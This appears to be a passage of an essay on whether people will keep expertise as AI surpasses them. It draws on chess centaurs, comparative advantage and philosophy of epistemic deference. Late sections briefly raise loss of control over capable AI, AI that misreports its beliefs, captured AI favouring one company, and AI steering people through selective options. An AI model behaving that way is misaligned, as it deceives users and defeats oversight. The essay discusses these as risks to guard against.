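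Personal relationships become more valuable for a similar reason. In TBPN's *Tyler Cowen on Kevin Warsh, Clawdbot, precious metals, and AI & unemployment* (2026), Cowen points out that every job applicant can now send a perfect cover letter, so it matters more whether someone will vouch for them.

This argument holds even if AI out-thinks everyone, because better reasoning doesn't by itself reveal what people have kept quiet. It fails if people tell the AI what they know, which they often have good reason to do. An assistant that can read a company's emails and listen to its meetings will give better advice than one that can't. Wei accepts that machines will gain access to some private knowledge. Cowen himself predicts that gathering data for AIs could become the largest sector of the economy after health care, and he imagines laws that would require companies to license their data. This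 work could last a long time, because he thinks the world will keep generating new data. But much of it would consist of giving AIs the private knowledge he expects people to hoard.

In the basic knowledge-collapse model, AI advises only on the particular case, while Cowen expects something like the reverse. If AI supplies the general knowledge instead, *X* in the equations rises and people study their own cases more. A doctor who has all of medicine at hand has more reason to find out whether her patient is taking the pills and what he eats. Instead of collapse, the model then predicts a partnership in which the doctor knows her patients well and may not know much medicine.

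But if people "hoard their secrets", as Cowen told TBPN they will, less of what they learn will reach everyone else. A programmer who used to post her bug fixes for strangers would share them only with her employer or friends.

### Comparative advantage

Schliesser ended the first version of *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, an essay on his blog Digressions & Impressions, by wishing that public commentators would apply the principle of comparative advantage. The argument from comparative advantage is the boldest one for a lasting division of work, because it grants that AI is better at everything.

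The economist David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage in 1817. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* explains it with a master weaver who is twice as fast as an apprentice at every task in the workshop. The apprentice still spends the day winding yarn onto bobbins, because every hour the master spends winding is an hour away from the loom.

To see how this works with AI, suppose an AI and a person can each either produce analyses or check them:

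| | Analyses in an hour | Checks in an hour | Analyses given up for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Person** | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Suppose a firm has ten hours of AI time and needs 40 checks. Working alone, the AI does the checks in four hours and produces 60 analyses in the other six. If a person joins for an hour and writes an analysis, the firm gets 61. If the person does four checks instead, the AI saves 0.4 hours, which it uses to produce four more analyses, and the firm gets 64. The AI is faster at both tasks, but the firm gains by giving some of the checking to the person.

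The same numbers limit what the person can earn. The firm could replace an hour of the person's checking with 0.4 hours of AI time, so it won't pay the person more than that AI time costs. If AI time costs $50 an hour, the limit is $20 an hour. If the price of AI time halves every year, the limit falls to about 63 cents after five years. The limit also falls if the AI gets faster at checking. If the AI could do 40 checks an hour, an hour of the person's work would be worth only a tenth of an hour of AI time.

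The price of AI time needn't fall so far, because it depends on what else the AI could be doing. If computing is scarce and drug companies are bidding for every hour of it, saving 0.4 hours of AI time is worth a lot. Noah Smith argues along these lines in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He claims that people could always have plentiful, well-paid jobs, however good AI gets, but stresses that he isn't promising they will.

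Restrepo (2025) works out what happens in the long run if computers can do all economically valuable work and computing keeps expanding. Wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. That share can shrink without wages falling if wages stay the same while the rest of the economy grows enormously. Some work may remain exclusively human, but only work the economy doesn't need in order to grow. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the related objection that comparative advantage guarantees some use for human labour but leaves open how many jobs there will be and what they will pay.

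The principle is even less useful for predicting whether people will know anything. Suppose the person in the example studies hard and learns to write three analyses an hour instead of one. Three analyses save 0.3 hours of AI time and four checks save 0.4, so the firm still wants the person to check, and the study was wasted. Learning to analyse makes the person more useful to the firm only if they can write more than four an hour. Getting faster at checking also makes them more useful, but some checks take no more understanding than comparing two columns of figures. The weaver's apprentice wound bobbins on the way to becoming a master, but a person who checks for an AI could be well suited to the job and have no reason to learn a more skilled one.

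### Choosing the goals

Even a perfect AI would need people to tell it what they want. David Oks, quoted in Daigle's *Don’t trust the robots, even if they won’t steal your job*, argues that the question is whether a person and an AI together produce more than the AI alone. He thinks they currently do, even in software engineering, partly because a programmer still has to tell the AI what they or their company would prefer.

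AI can't be better than people at having people's preferences, so this argument holds however capable AI becomes. But having a preference doesn't take much knowledge. The patient in 2045 only has to want to live and keep climbing the stairs. An AI may also be able to guess what someone wants. Cowen told Sana that he had asked an AI which New York concerts he might enjoy that evening, and that its first choice, a jazz quartet, was correct. He thinks it may know him intellectually better than almost any human does.

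Asking an AI good questions takes more knowledge than just asking it questions. On the podcast EconTalk (2026), Cowen called teaching people to ask better questions "an unending task". A reader of the *Odyssey* can get more out of an AI by knowing to ask whether the poem was composed orally, or what people in it used for money. The host, Russ Roberts, suggested asking the AI for good questions. Cowen answered that the reader would still have to decide what the questions were for and how to follow them up.

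The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Strange Knowledgeability*, goes further and argues that the more there is to know, the more a person needs to know, because "what you know shapes what you can see". But he doesn't expect most people to act on this. He thinks that ever since Diderot's encyclopaedia in the 18th century, easy answers have used up most people's curiosity before they reached a question that nobody had answered. He calls these people "post-curious", and expects AI to leave most people equally uninterested in finding new perspectives. He bases this conjecture on one book about the encyclopaedia's publishing history, but if he is right, most people could stop acquiring knowledge even though it is still valuable.

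People may also insist on keeping some decisions whether or not they decide well. Cowen thinks AIs could write better laws for AI than people will, but that people won't let them. He also thinks that someone will have to take legal responsibility, and that people will want to argue among themselves about which institutions are legitimate. That would keep a person in charge, but a legislator can vote for an AI-drafted bill without understanding it.

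### Wanting a person to do it

Some work is worth more because a person did it. Cowen's examples include Hegel's philosophy and a Taylor Swift song about being in love. He thinks a philosopher who competes with AI at proving theorems will lose, but one whose readers care who is speaking may not. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* notes that before industrialisation it was hard to separate a product from its maker, because everyone knew their weaver and their baker. If machines make most things cheaply, that personal connection may become scarce.

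An AI that is better at everything doesn't undermine this preference, because customers aren't paying for the better product. But they may not be paying for knowledge either. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Cowen expects charisma and appearance to matter more, and "the egghead class" to lose status. He has moved about two-thirds of his own effort from writing to talks, podcasts and mentoring. He did this after decades of reading, but someone who starts out as a performer at 20 may never do that reading.

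### How long the partnership might last

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, combines several of these arguments in *The Cyborg Era*, his name for the period when people and AI both contribute substantially to many kinds of work. He argues that a person keeps a comparative advantage as long as the person and the AI together do even slightly better than the AI alone. He expects this to last for some time, because AI's abilities arrive unevenly and much work is physical. Products also have to suit local needs and laws, and it takes work to organise intelligence so that people benefit from it. People's changing tastes also keep creating new things to do.

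Krier also describes how the era could end. AI would have to be so superior that a person gets in the way, computing would have to be highly abundant, the bottlenecks would have to disappear, and people would have to want nothing specifically human. He calls these "pretty stringent conditions", but he expects the era to last something like ten to twenty years. He gave that estimate to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the conditions are too stringent.

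AI's superiority matters most for what people will know, and people could start to get in the way long before the other conditions are met. In the example of analyses and checks, suppose the AI spends half an hour handing over work and dealing with the replies for every hour the person works. The person saves 0.4 hours of AI time but uses up 0.5, so the firm does better without them. This can happen while computing is still scarce and audiences still pay to hear human singers.

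Slow institutions might delay people's dependence on AI. Kapoor and his co-authors expect the speed of AI's effects to be set more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's abilities. Cowen estimates that 40% to 50% of the American economy, including government, higher education and health care, will be very slow to adjust, and he notes that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. Delay would keep people practising their skills for longer, but it isn't a reason to prefer dividing the work with AI, because a hospital that puts off adopting a better system keeps its doctors knowledgeable while giving its patients worse care.

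The arguments sort as follows:

| Reason for dividing the work | Does it hold if AI is better at everything? | Does it reward people for knowing a lot? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is weaker at open-ended work | No | Yes |
| Experts have to check opaque answers | No, unless the law insists on a person | Yes, though perhaps only a few people |
| Tools extend people's expertise | No | Yes |
| Experiments need human hands | Only until robots can do the work | Not much |
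| People know things that nobody has told AI | Yes, until they tell it | Yes, about their own circumstances |
| People have a comparative advantage | Yes, while computing is scarce and people don't get in the way | Not necessarily |
| People choose the goals | Yes | Only if they want to choose well |
| Customers want a person | Yes | Sometimes |

Most of the arguments that people will keep work that depends on broad knowledge fail once AI is better at everything, and most of the arguments that still hold are for work that depends on something else. So people could keep a share of the work and still lose much of what they know. Choosing goals is the most promising exception, because it will always be up to people and they can choose better if they understand their options. The doctor of 2045 could learn enough about the three drugs to discuss with her patient which side effects to risk. Her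 hospital could require this even if she never improved on the AI's choice of drugs.

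## The case that the partnership will not last, and the example of chess

Even Krier, who is hopeful about people and AI working together, expects the partnership to last only ten to twenty years. Others see it as a stage that each kind of work passes through, sometimes quickly. They accept that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone, but think this stops being true once the AI is good enough. Their usual example is chess, where this has already happened.

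### Three periods

*Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post based mostly on the ideas of the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, divides the history of a field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which helps a little at most. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, so a team of both outperforms either alone. In the AI period, the AI alone does as well as the team, and the person's contribution is "negligible to negative". The post placed high-level management in the human period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess and Go in the AI period.

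Some fields may never reach the AI period, and others may skip the cyborg period. The post argues that even a short cyborg period could matter a lot, because people will probably make the main decisions about using AI while it lasts. They will also still have their own knowledge during that time. A hospital that wants doctors who can work without AI has to act while it still employs some who can teach the others.

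A commenter on the post argues that a person can make a team worse, even though they could always accept the AI's answer, because they may not be able to tell when to overrule it. The expert who checks an AI that is right 99% of the time has this problem, and spoils about four correct answers for each wrong one they fix.

The same comment proposes a test of which period a field is in, based on how someone with $1,000 to spend on a project would get the best result. In the human period, they would spend it all on people. In the cyborg period, they would spend some on people and some on AI, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, moving a dollar from AI to people would make the result worse. The comment doesn't settle how to count people who only tell the AI what they want, and who might remain valuable in any period.

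Zvi Mowshowitz applies this kind of reasoning to jobs in his reply to Krier. He thinks Krier's ten to twenty years is plausible if life otherwise stays fairly normal. But he expects that, by default, people will lose control of sufficiently capable AI, which would make jobs irrelevant. He also disagrees with Krier's view of how the period would go, in which people keep a role as long as they add even a little. Mowshowitz answers that involving slow humans isn't cheap, and that a business might need very few of them.

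Krier also expects people's wants to keep growing, which would create new work. Mowshowitz points out that a new task employs people only if they can do it better than the AI, or almost as well, so that they are still worth using. During the cyborg era, someone who loses one job can move to another until AI takes that one too. Once the era ends, AI does each new job from the first day. Mowshowitz therefore expects unemployment to rise steadily through the second half of the era.

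If he is right, people could stop learning well before the partnership ends. A specialist doctor may train for more than ten years and expect to practise for thirty. A student who thinks the job will last only five years after she qualifies has much less reason to start training, even if specialists would still be improving on the AI's decisions throughout her training.

New PhD students brought this worry to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in August 2026. In *Centaur Math* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he wrote that mathematics was in its centaur stage, in which mathematicians and AI can each prove theorems the other can't and do best together. He compared the AI to a pretty good PhD student who still needs direction, encouragement and checking. In the next stage, which he calls Math AGI, no person could solve a problem that AI couldn't, with rare exceptions. Fortnow isn't sure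 that mathematics will ever reach that stage, but he notes that chess had only "a short centaur moment".

### How the chess partnership began and ended

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls thinking that computers were good at what people were bad at, and vice versa, so he tried combining them in what he called Advanced Chess. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played six games, each consulting a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov was better at calculating, and the computers cancelled that advantage.

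In 2005 the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams that combined the two dominated. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who entered as ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they competed against. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov's team in the final with one win and three draws.

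Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse one. But the amateurs' own account, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), suggests that they needed to know a lot about working with chess programs, or engines, even if they were ignorant by a grandmaster's standards. They usually picked up to three candidate moves, divided up the analysis, and compared the verdicts of two engines whose weaknesses they had studied. Stephen had tested the opening they used in the decisive game in hundreds of earlier games. At one point in that game, nearly every engine recommended the same pawn move, but they moved the queen because they thought this would spoil the opponent's only sensible plan.

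Such knowledge helped because engines were weaker in quiet positions that needed long-term plans, and a person could supply the plan. Programmers had worked with strong players to turn chess knowledge into rules for judging a position, which engines combined with enormous amounts of calculation. Engines had this weakness because players couldn't put everything they knew into rules. In *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a commentator calls some weak squares "quite ugly just on the eye" and admits to being unable to explain why.

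By 2017 this advantage was disappearing. An engine won that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best team that included a person came third. In December, Google DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started from random moves and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-runs, treated this as the end of the partnership. AlphaZero hadn't played against any centaurs, so its results didn't show this directly, but it had learned the skill that people were still contributing without anyone explaining it. In 2019 Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same ideas, overtook the best engine of the older kind while examining about a thousandth as many moves.

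The gap between chess engines and people is now very large. Anicker gives the best engine's estimated rating as 3642 and the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen, as 2882. If the two rating scales matched exactly, which they don't, Carlsen at his best could expect to score about one point in 80 games. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that an engine playing without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in fast online games. Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* quotes Kasparov calling the period in which people and machines competed "a tiny dot on the historical timeline".

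### Whether people still add anything in slow chess

None of this rules out that a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone. The best place to look for evidence is correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may use engines because nobody could enforce a ban.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, thinks people do add something. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes an older game in which engines favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. He found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In the championship final, he spent nearly 40 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent push one pawn a single square. He says elsewhere that no computer would have found this sequence. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he also argues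 that when an engine rates several moves almost equally, people "would be daft to accept arbitrarily the top choice".

The results are less encouraging. The game with the long manoeuvre ended in a draw after 119 moves. Edwards took the title with two wins. One came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other, according to a commenter on *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, came when an opponent withdrew. 200 Open Games (2023), a sceptical chess blog, counts only one game in the final won through play. Edwards says that his earlier successes came before the new engines and that winning has become very difficult.

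In the next final, which ended in August 2025, nobody won a game through play. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten awarded because one player, a former champion, had died. Ten players shared the title. By the time of the following year's report (Tani, 2026), 54% of the games in the next final had finished, again all as draws.

That makes about 183 games without a win at the board. If as many as 2% of such games were won, a run this long would happen only about one time in 40. But the draws are ambiguous evidence, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw. Two players who each improve on their engines would still draw if the engines were already close to perfect. The draws do suggest that the best players' contributions are too small to beat rivals who also have engines. To find out whether those players add anything,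 someone would have to match strong correspondence players against an unguided engine with equal computing power and time.

People probably still add a little, mostly by choosing which openings their engines should explore. *200 Open Games* accepts that a person with an engine might be very slightly stronger than the engine alone. But a reply on *Cyborg Periods* argues that extra hardware could now replace whatever the person contributes, which would put chess in the AI period by the $1,000 test.

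Correspondence players haven't given up. The federation couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to play in the latest final, but 221 people entered the 2026 preliminaries, 23% more than the year before. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a trial of a scoring system that distinguishes between draws, because about 98% of games in many tournaments now end in a draw.

### What chess players know

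Anicker studied how engines have affected professional chess, using about 271 hours of commentary on top tournaments from 2013 to 2024. He argues that people have given up all authority over which moves are good. Players now measure the "accuracy" of a game by how closely it follows the engine's choices. When commentators praise a move that the engine rates poorly, they add that it is good "practically speaking".

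Grandmasters still know a great deal, but they don't always understand what they have memorised. They learn long opening sequences from engines and often make mistakes soon after an opponent departs from the sequence. Some players deliberately choose slightly worse moves to provoke these mistakes. Chess used to have rival schools with different principles, but Anicker thinks only one is left, because everyone studies with the same engines. Kitcher's chemists would be in the same position if they all took advice from one AI.

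Spectators depend on engines in a different way. In 2013 the world championship commentators worked without an engine, and viewers with one at home often knew more than they did. Since 2014 broadcasts have usually shown a bar indicating who is ahead, but not the engine's recommended move. A beginner can now see that a grandmaster has blundered without knowing why. Both the audience and the prizes have grown.

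So professional chess players are informed dependents, but their reason for studying doesn't apply to most jobs. The rules forbid using an engine during a game, so a grandmaster who knows less than her opponent will usually lose, however good her engine at home is. The doctor of 2045 has the AI beside her all day, and her patients have no reason to want it switched off.

Anicker similarly distinguishes activities in which people value human participation for itself from those they value for the result. Audiences want to watch people struggle, make mistakes and care about winning, while in radiology an accurate diagnosis matters most. Fortnow doubts that people would enjoy watching mathematicians weaker than AI the way they enjoy watching chess players. Other professions that want to keep their members knowledgeable may have to create something like the tournament rule, such as regular exams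 or cases handled without AI.

### How far other work resembles chess

Chess is unusually easy for AI to master because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and an engine can generate as much practice as it needs by playing itself. Someone replying to avturchin's post *Gwern about centaurs* (2018) objected that nobody can generalise from such games to everything people do. Gwern, the writer whose comments the post quotes, answered that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess when it seemed to suggest that people would have a lasting role.

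That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it doesn't show that other work will follow chess. Anicker expects people to resist replacement longer where skill is hard to measure, as in journalism, partly because they can dispute whether the AI is better. He thinks poetry and other high art may never reach the AI period.

Yet AI is improving quickly on work without a clear winner. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

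This weakens the argument that AI can master only work with a built-in score. But it doesn't show that freelance work has reached the AI period, since the agents still fall short on more than half of the projects. Freelance projects are also easier to judge than a bus network or a company's strategy, because each ends in a product that someone can compare with a professional's. And the index tests agents working alone, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show whether a person could improve on their work.

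In chess, people had little left to add to a computer's play about twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Gwern estimates that the partnership between people and computers was useful for barely a decade in chess and for a year at best in Go. He thinks the chess partnership would have ended sooner if companies had kept up serious research after 1997. Kasparov likewise recalls that IBM shut down Deep Blue and that other chess projects lost their sponsors. Companies are unlikely to neglect programming or medicine in the same way, so the partnership in those fields may last less than twenty years.

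## The case for deferring to a system that knows more

Once a person can no longer improve on an AI's answers, she has to decide what to do when her own opinion conflicts with them. One view is that she should set her opinion aside, as Hardwig thinks laypeople sometimes should with a human expert. But philosophers disagree about how completely she should defer, and about what people lose by deferring even when the answers are right.

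### Replacing one's own reasons, or weighing them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks a person should defer to an authority completely. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she applies Joseph Raz's theory of political authority to belief. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light because the law requires it. She may also be in a hurry or worry about the fine, but she doesn't weigh these things when deciding whether to stop. Similarly, when an authority believes something, this gives a person a reason to believe it that replaces her other reasons instead of being added to them. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

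Someone is an authority for you if you judge, as carefully as you can, that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Zagzebski says a GPS system can be an authority in this sense, though she thinks human authority is stronger because it involves trust between people. She also argues that people who defer still govern themselves, because their own judgment led them to the authority.

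The main argument for pre-emption is about accuracy. Suppose a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time. Raz and Zagzebski conclude that people who find an authority more reliable than themselves should follow it every time, because whenever they overrule it they rely on their own less accurate judgment.

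Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that people should treat experts as advisers, weighing their testimony along with the rest of the evidence, as a jury does. People who do this can give an expert so much weight that they always follow the expert's judgment, and they will then do as well as the rats without replacing any of their own reasons. They can do even better by making an exception when they know that the expert is wrong.

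### A yes-or-no question

Suppose the doctor of 2045 has to decide whether a patient has a certain infection, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. The AI gets such questions right 95% of the time and the doctor gets them right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 patients, one would expect:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 57 | 38 |
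| **AI wrong** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a doctor and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients. The doctor is right about 60 and the AI about 95. The AI is right about 38 of the 41 patients they disagree on (93%) and 57 of the 59 they agree on (97%). If the doctor weighs her own opinion, she will be slightly less confident in the AI's answer when they disagree and slightly more confident when they agree, but she will choose it every time. If she went with her own opinion in half of the disagreements, she would be right about 77.5% of patients instead of 95%.

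So Zagzebski and Lackey would recommend the same answers here. Weighing her own judgement against the AI's would change the doctor's choice if she were much better on some cases than on others. Suppose that in one case out of 20 she recognises something she has seen many times, and is right 99% of the time in those cases. If she overrules the AI only then, accuracy rises from 95% to 95.2%, or two more correct answers per thousand patients. If she feels just as sure but is right only 90% of the time, accuracy falls to 94.75%. Her gain is small and depends on recognising when she is more likely than the AI to be right, which many people may not be good at.

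She might also know something that the AI has left out. Suppose only one patient in 100 has the infection, and the AI is right 95% of the time about both infected and healthy patients. Out of 10,000 patients, it will correctly flag 95 who are infected and wrongly flag 495 who aren't, so a flagged patient has only a 16% chance of being infected. A doctor who knows how rare the infection is should still bet that a flagged patient isn't infected. But an AI with this information will already have included it in its answer.

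The philosopher Arnon Keren, to whom Zagzebski replies, points out that a person can also suspend judgment. Suppose the treatment is dangerous, and worth giving only if the patient is more than 95% likely to be infected. If the doctor and the AI both think the patient is infected, she should give the treatment. If the AI thinks so but she disagrees, she should order another test. So her opinion is useful even though it never changes which answer is more likely. Zagzebski answers that an authority can also recommend suspending judgment. An AI could do so here if the doctor told it what she thought, but she would first have to form an opinion of her own.

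If eight doctors who are each right 60% of the time independently disagree with the AI, their combined opinion should outweigh it, though seven wouldn't be enough. But if all eight replace their opinions with the AI's before they speak, nobody will find out that they disagreed. Deferring to the AI can therefore be the best policy for each doctor and still leave the hospital without a warning that the AI may be wrong.

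### AI as an authority

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends the dispute over what counts as an epistemic authority to AI. Some philosophers think an authority must have beliefs and be able to explain its judgments, which might rule out AI. Rico Hauswald requires only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and argues that some AI systems may qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". Lange agrees, and he finds it so plausible that AI already plays this role that he sees this as a reason to doubt the stricter definition.

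But Lange doesn't think people should let an AI's answers replace their own reasons. Users may assume that an AI with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. Unreliable human experts often give themselves away by hesitating or contradicting themselves, and he thinks AI systems show fewer such signs. He also worries that a doctor who gives up her own reasoning may get only a verdict in return.

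Today's systems write out explanations and express doubt, which weakens these last two objections, but this may not continue. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports a warning from Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it out.

Lange's own rule is that people should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider in four situations:

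- The question is outside the area in which testers have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- An equally reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI probably hasn't considered.

He argues that experts would keep their skills under this rule because they would have to watch for the exceptions. This seems optimistic, since a doctor would have to stay alert without getting more time or reward for doing so. Regulators and testers could also watch for the first three situations on everyone's behalf. Only the last one needs the doctor herself, and the reasons she can add will often come from knowing her patient rather than from knowing medicine.

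The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a much broader rule in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it as the idea that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than people's. It is hard to dispute that its beliefs would be more accurate, but people can defer to them only if the system reports them honestly, which a system that knows a great deal may not do.

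Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, distinguishes two ways of deferring to minds that understand much more than we do. He imagines ten million digital minds, each running on computers that fill a 50-floor building, spending a thousand years trying to understand the world. Concrete deference means expecting them to have better answers to today's questions, such as which drugs work against a cancer or how a minimum wage affects unemployment. Sublime deference means expecting them to think in ways we can't follow, about things we have no concepts for. Someone in 1500 might have expected us to know the best exorcism techniques by now, without foreseeing that our concepts would change. Carlsmith thinks both kinds of deference are appropriate.

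The argument from accuracy supports deferring to an AI on concrete questions much better than on questions people can't ask. People can ask about a cancer drug and see whether patients recover, but they can't build up a record of an AI's answers to questions they can't ask. The AI may also reject a question, as a modern doctor would reject one about exorcism, and people may not know whether to trust the rejection.

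### Failure, capture and bad values

Lackey warns that someone who defers completely to an authority and later has to reject it will probably face "epistemic catastrophe", because they won't have gathered other evidence, listened to opposing views, or thought the question through. For the doctor of 2045, this could happen whenever the system goes down.

People who favour deference can answer that keeping human skills as a fallback may do more harm than good. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 people a year for a serious illness. The AI saves 90% of them, doctors who have kept their skills would save 70%, and doctors who haven't would save 30%. If the AI is down 1% of the time, skilled doctors save 40 more people a year than unskilled ones. But if the doctors keep their skills by treating 5% of patients without the AI, about 100 more people die each year. On these made-up numbers, the fallback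 saves lives overall only if the AI is down more than 2.5% of the time.

Doctors could prepare for an AI failure without overruling the AI. They could practise on simulated patients, as pilots practise in flight simulators, or write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This takes time but doesn't harm patients. The risk of failure is therefore a reason for hospitals to pay for practice, but a weak reason for doctors to overrule the AI.

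Capture is more dangerous than failure because it is harder to notice. Someone who controls an AI could make it favour one company's drugs while it still answers nearly every other question correctly. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey raises the problem of experts who exploit the people who defer to them. A person who has set aside all her own reasons has little basis for resisting such an expert.

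Careful reflection may not protect people from deferring to a bad source. Zagzebski also allows people to defer to a source if the resulting beliefs are more likely to survive their own careful reflection. Lackey objects that someone who grew up among white supremacists could honestly judge that the group's beliefs pass this test, because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with. A group's beliefs pass more easily the more insular it is. Lange thinks an AI that selects what people read could have a similar effect, and that its users might find it nearly impossible to notice.

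Zagzebski argues that people can stop deferring in extreme cases. If a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, she can stop treating him as an authority, because she is surer that this is a bad idea than she is of his expertise. Lackey replies that the advice sounds outrageous only because of what the patient already knows about pills, so she is weighing the evidence herself. On either account, the patient needs some knowledge of her own. Almost anyone knows enough to refuse 4,000 pills, but a voter would need to know a lot to spot a pension plan that subtly favours one generation over another.

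An AI with bad values could answer every factual question correctly and still steer people through the options it chose to mention. People couldn't detect this from its record on facts, and nobody can compile a similar record for values. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who notes that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who is right, and that morality doesn't have one. So even if Bostrom's principle is right about drugs and proofs, people have much less evidence for applying it to what they should want.

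It would be unreasonable to expect everyone to know enough to audit an AI. A few thousand people who understood the systems and the subjects well might be enough, and everyone else could defer to them. But these auditors couldn't get all their knowledge from the system they were auditing, so some people would still have to learn the subjects without relying on it.

### Knowing things for their own sake

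Deference can also leave people without understanding. Lackey gives the example of Matilda, an oncologist who has the day off when a patient's test results arrive. Her colleague Nancy reads them and has time to tell her only that the patient, Derek, has pancreatic cancer. Nancy is reliable, so Matilda may well know the diagnosis. Lackey thinks Matilda still shouldn't flatly tell Derek that he has cancer, because an expert who gives a diagnosis has to be able to answer questions about it.

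The doctor of 2045 would be in Matilda's position with every patient. She could let her patients question the AI directly, and it might well explain the diagnosis better than she could. This would help the patients, but the doctor would lose her part in the conversation and perhaps her reason to be there.

Pre-emption seems most wasteful when a person already understands the matter. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger objects to a "Hobbesian approach" to authority. Suppose a student works through a proof, sees why it is right, and then hears that a famous mathematician agrees. If the mathematician's word replaces her own reasons, she now believes the theorem because someone told her it was true, which seems worse than believing it because she understood the proof.

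Zagzebski can answer much of this. She says that someone who defers to an authority keeps their other reasons and only stops counting them when deciding what to believe, so the student still has the proof. She also grants that nobody can get moral understanding just by taking an authority's word, though other people can help. A person can therefore let the AI settle whether something is true and go on studying why it is true.

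Someone who can defer to an AI may not bother to learn much herself, but some reasons for knowing things don't depend on making better decisions. Aristotle began his *Metaphysics* by saying that all people by nature desire to know, and many people read about black holes with no practical use for the knowledge. Knowledge also changes what people can enjoy. Someone who has studied harmony will hear more in a string quartet, however well an AI could describe it to her.

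Other reasons concern relationships. Suppose a man asks an AI whether he owes his sister an apology, and it correctly says yes. If he apologises without seeing what he did wrong, his sister gets less than she was owed, because she wants him to understand. A more accurate AI wouldn't change that. Similarly, a father who has an AI remind him of his daughter's friends' names may never get one wrong, but he doesn't know his daughter as well as a father who remembers them.

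These reasons would still hold even if an AI knew everything, but they don't require anyone to know very much in general. The brother has to understand his sister, but he doesn't need to know any pharmacology. The reasons also don't count against deferring on practical matters, since someone could follow an AI's advice at work all day and study astronomy in the evening. Deferring might even give her more time for it. But these reasons can't make an uncurious person study.

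### Who decides

Even people who happily defer to an AI about medicine may not want it to govern them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) collects several arguments for separating expertise from political authority. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's life. By this definition, even a perfectly kind superintelligent ruler would make people unfree, because they would depend on it staying kind.

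Raz is more accommodating. He thinks an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they do have to be able to judge its record. Rost thinks people often couldn't judge the record of an authority far more capable than they are.

Legislatures give power to central banks, which know more about money, and this works because legislators can watch the bank, judge its results, and take the power back. Rost tests a limited governing role for a superintelligence against six requirements, including accountability and the possibility of correction, and finds basic failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the AI's remit and making the arrangement more resilient. Rost thinks the other two, giving citizens reasons they can follow and protecting them from domination, need new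 political theory. He also argues that the usual safeguards would weaken together, because they all rely on people being able to oversee the ruler.

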